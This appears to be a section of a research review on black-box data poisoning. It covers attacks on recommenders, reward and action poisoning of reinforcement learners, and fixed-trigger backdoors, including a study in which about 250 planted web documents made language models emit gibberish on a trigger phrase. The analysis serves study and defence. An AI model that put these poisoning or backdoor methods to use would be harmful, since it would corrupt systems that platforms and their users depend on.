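### Recommenders: the same accounts poison and query

Recommender systems give outsiders much better access. They learn from what users click, buy and rate, and they show their output to anyone with an account. An attacker can use fake accounts both to inject training data and to see what the system recommends afterwards.

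PoisonRec, published by Song and colleagues in 2020, uses this feedback for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of such attacks, the agent injects made-up behaviour into the recommender and uses the resulting rewards to improve its strategy, without knowing the model. For example, to promote a seller's phone charger, the agent might have fake accounts view a popular phone, then a case, then the charger. If the charger then appears in more recommendations, the agent becomes more likely to choose similar sequences. CopyAttack, from 2021, uses separate "spy" accounts to check whether the fake data has worked.

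The review also warns that reinforcement learning uses data inefficiently and can be unstable. Both problems matter when each reward depends on the victim retraining.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, returned to a surrogate for this reason. They estimated that retraining an online system once takes a few hours to days. Their attacker also gets only limited feedback and doesn't know when the system retrains. Their attack, LOKI, trains its agent on a simulator, a group of recommenders that rank items by weighted vote. To build the simulator, the attacker needs the full activity history of all users, which few platforms would publish.

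Retraining even the simulator for every trial would be slow, so LOKI estimates the effect of one injected action on a target item's score:

change in score ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here N is the number of training samples, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the injected sample, ∇f is the gradient of the target item's score, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L determines the direction the parameters would shift, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in score. For a model with one parameter, with ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3, the score rises by 1.5/N. If N is 100,000, the increase is only 0.000015, so the attacker has to combine many fake actions.

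Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon data covering 22,363 users and 12,101 beauty products. With fake accounts equal to 3% of the real users and 15 actions per account, the attacker would add about 670 accounts, and about 10,000 actions to the 146,031 real actions. LOKI got its target products into the top ten recommendations about eight times as often, on average, as the best simple method. The absolute effect was small. Against one recommender, the rate was 5.5%, or about one of the 20 target users. They call their test "leave-one-out", but also write that the simulator combined all the methods, so it may have included the type of model under attack.

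### U2: exploring through other learners

A poisoner gets faster feedback when the victim itself uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the victim observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. An attacker who can see this exchange learns something every time.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes U2, an attack designed for an attacker who initially knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. A series of learners take turns in the same environment, and the attacker can change each reward before the learner sees it. The attacker wants the learners to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for each state. At each step, the attacker's loss is the size of the change to the reward, plus a penalty λ if the learner departs from the target policy.

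An attacker who knew the environment would leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and lower the others just enough to make the target policy the best one. Suppose braking would bring a total future reward of 10 and accelerating, the target action, would bring 8. The attacker would subtract slightly more than 2 from the reward for braking. Once the learner preferred to accelerate, it would rarely brake, so the attacker would have few rewards left to change.

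U2's attacker has to discover these values first:

1. Replace every reward with the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1, whatever the learner does.
2. Record the true rewards and the states that follow each action. After each learner, calculate which environments are consistent with the data.
3. Stop once the data are good enough to keep the cost of a departure from the target within a chosen amount m of the cost with full knowledge.
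4. For all remaining learners, lower the rewards for other actions by enough to work in every environment that is still possible.

The coin tosses force the learner to explore. With these rewards, no action is better than any other, but a learner that has tried an action only a few times can't rule out that it is slightly better. If the learner stopped there, it would choose badly in an environment where that action was better. Rakhsha and colleagues used this argument to prove that a learner which reliably finds nearly optimal policies must try every action in every state many times.

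They then proved that, with high probability, the average cost per step is at most

(k₀/L) × exploration cost + (D + λ + m) × share of steps off target

L is the number of learners, k₀ is the most learners the attacker needs for exploration, and D is the largest reduction an attacker with full knowledge would make. Because k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the first term shrinks as more learners arrive. The second term shrinks as each learner trains longer. If D is 2, λ is 1, m is 0.5 and the learners leave the target in at most 5% of steps, the bound for an attacker with full knowledge is 0.15, and U2's bound is 0.175 plus the amount exploration adds.

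By the paper's formulas, that exploration could require over 700 million observations of every action in every state in the worst case, given ten states, four actions, 1,000 learners, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 for future rewards. A real attack might need far fewer, but the paper's main text includes no experiments showing how many.

U2 builds a model of the environment but needs no surrogate for the learner. It still requires a lot of access, because the attacker must see every reward and be able to alter it. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a platform's ranking system, but such a seller controls only some of the rewards and can't see everything the system observes.

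### Other attacks on reinforcement learning

An attacker can also tamper with the learner's actions. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021), the attacker sits between the learner and the environment, leaves target actions unchanged, and sometimes replaces other actions with the one that seems worst. The learner attributes the poor result to the action it chose. The attacker estimates which action is worst from the rewards and states they observe, so they need no surrogate model. Liu and Lai proved that the number of replacements grows more slowly than the number of steps. The attack can't teach the worst possible policy, because the attacker would have no worse action to substitute.

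Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with exploration. Their attacker subtracts a penalty from each reward:

penalty = Δ × distance between the chosen action and the target action

The distance runs from 0 to 1. If a steering command ranges from −1 to 1, a target of 0.2 and a choice of 0.6 give a distance of 0.2. With Δ = 5, the attacker then subtracts 1 from the reward. The attacker needs to see the state and the action to calculate this, but doesn't learn from past observations. Xu and Singh report that this rule moved several modern learning algorithms towards the target in standard simulated tasks. Their guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best policy under the altered rewards. If Δ is too small to outweigh the real advantage of another action, the target won't be the best policy under those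 rewards.

The attack in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) relies more on feedback. The attacker changes the rewards and states that the learner sees, and uses the observed transitions to estimate how to adjust these changes. With probability δ, the attacker replaces the true next state with a random one that the same action could have produced. Suppose a move in a maze succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. With δ = 0.5, the learner sees it succeed 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time. The attacker needs to know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are.

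Li and colleagues tested their method in a maze, which is weak evidence about larger systems. They call U2 heuristic and say it is hard to decide when its attacker should stop exploring. U2 does have an explicit stopping rule with a proof, but their practical concern seems fair given the number of observations involved.

### Fixed triggers

To plant a simple backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to some training examples and gives them all the same wrong label. For example, adding a small yellow square to pictures mislabelled "dog" could make a network classify any picture with that square as a dog. The attacker needs no gradient, query or surrogate, but must be able to choose the labels. Attackers who have to leave the labels correct, as in MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, can't use this method.

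Some reported cases of real poisoning were equally crude. Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users. Tay's users could read its replies and adapt, so they may have used some trial and error, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone used a surrogate model.

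Language models are exposed to fixed triggers because developers train them on huge amounts of public text, and anyone can publish a web page. The text also serves as its own label, because the model learns to predict whatever comes next. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this attack on models they had trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

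About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the number of documents mattered more than their share of the data. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken more than 600 times as much material.

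The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. The result doesn't show that 250 documents would also make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, or that the number stays the same for much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's selection and filtering of web pages. They wouldn't have to train their own model, but they would rely on published experiments like this one to estimate how many documents to plant.

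### Whether the claim still holds

The claim still looks sound for the survey's main subject, classifiers that an organisation trains on collected data. ZO-Min-Max is the clearest counterexample here, but it requires access that outsiders don't have. Frequent retraining alone doesn't make attackers switch to queries, because they also need feedback from the retrained model. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) deals with neural networks that decode radio signals and keep learning during use, and its attack still relies on a surrogate model.

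Recommenders provide that feedback, but the amount an attacker can collect varies, and the papers on the two 2020 attacks reached opposite conclusions about whether it was enough. The claim fits reinforcement learning poorly. None of the four attacks described above needs a surrogate for the learner, and two of them appeared before the survey. These examples don't cover the whole literature, so they can't establish what "most" attacks do.

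How central surrogates are to black-box poisoning also depends on which attacks count as black-box. The survey by Cinà and colleagues divides black-box attacks into those that transfer from a surrogate and those that use queries. A fixed-trigger attack fits neither group, even though the attacker may know nothing about the model. If such attacks count as black-box poisoning, surrogates are much less central to the field than the survey's wording suggests.
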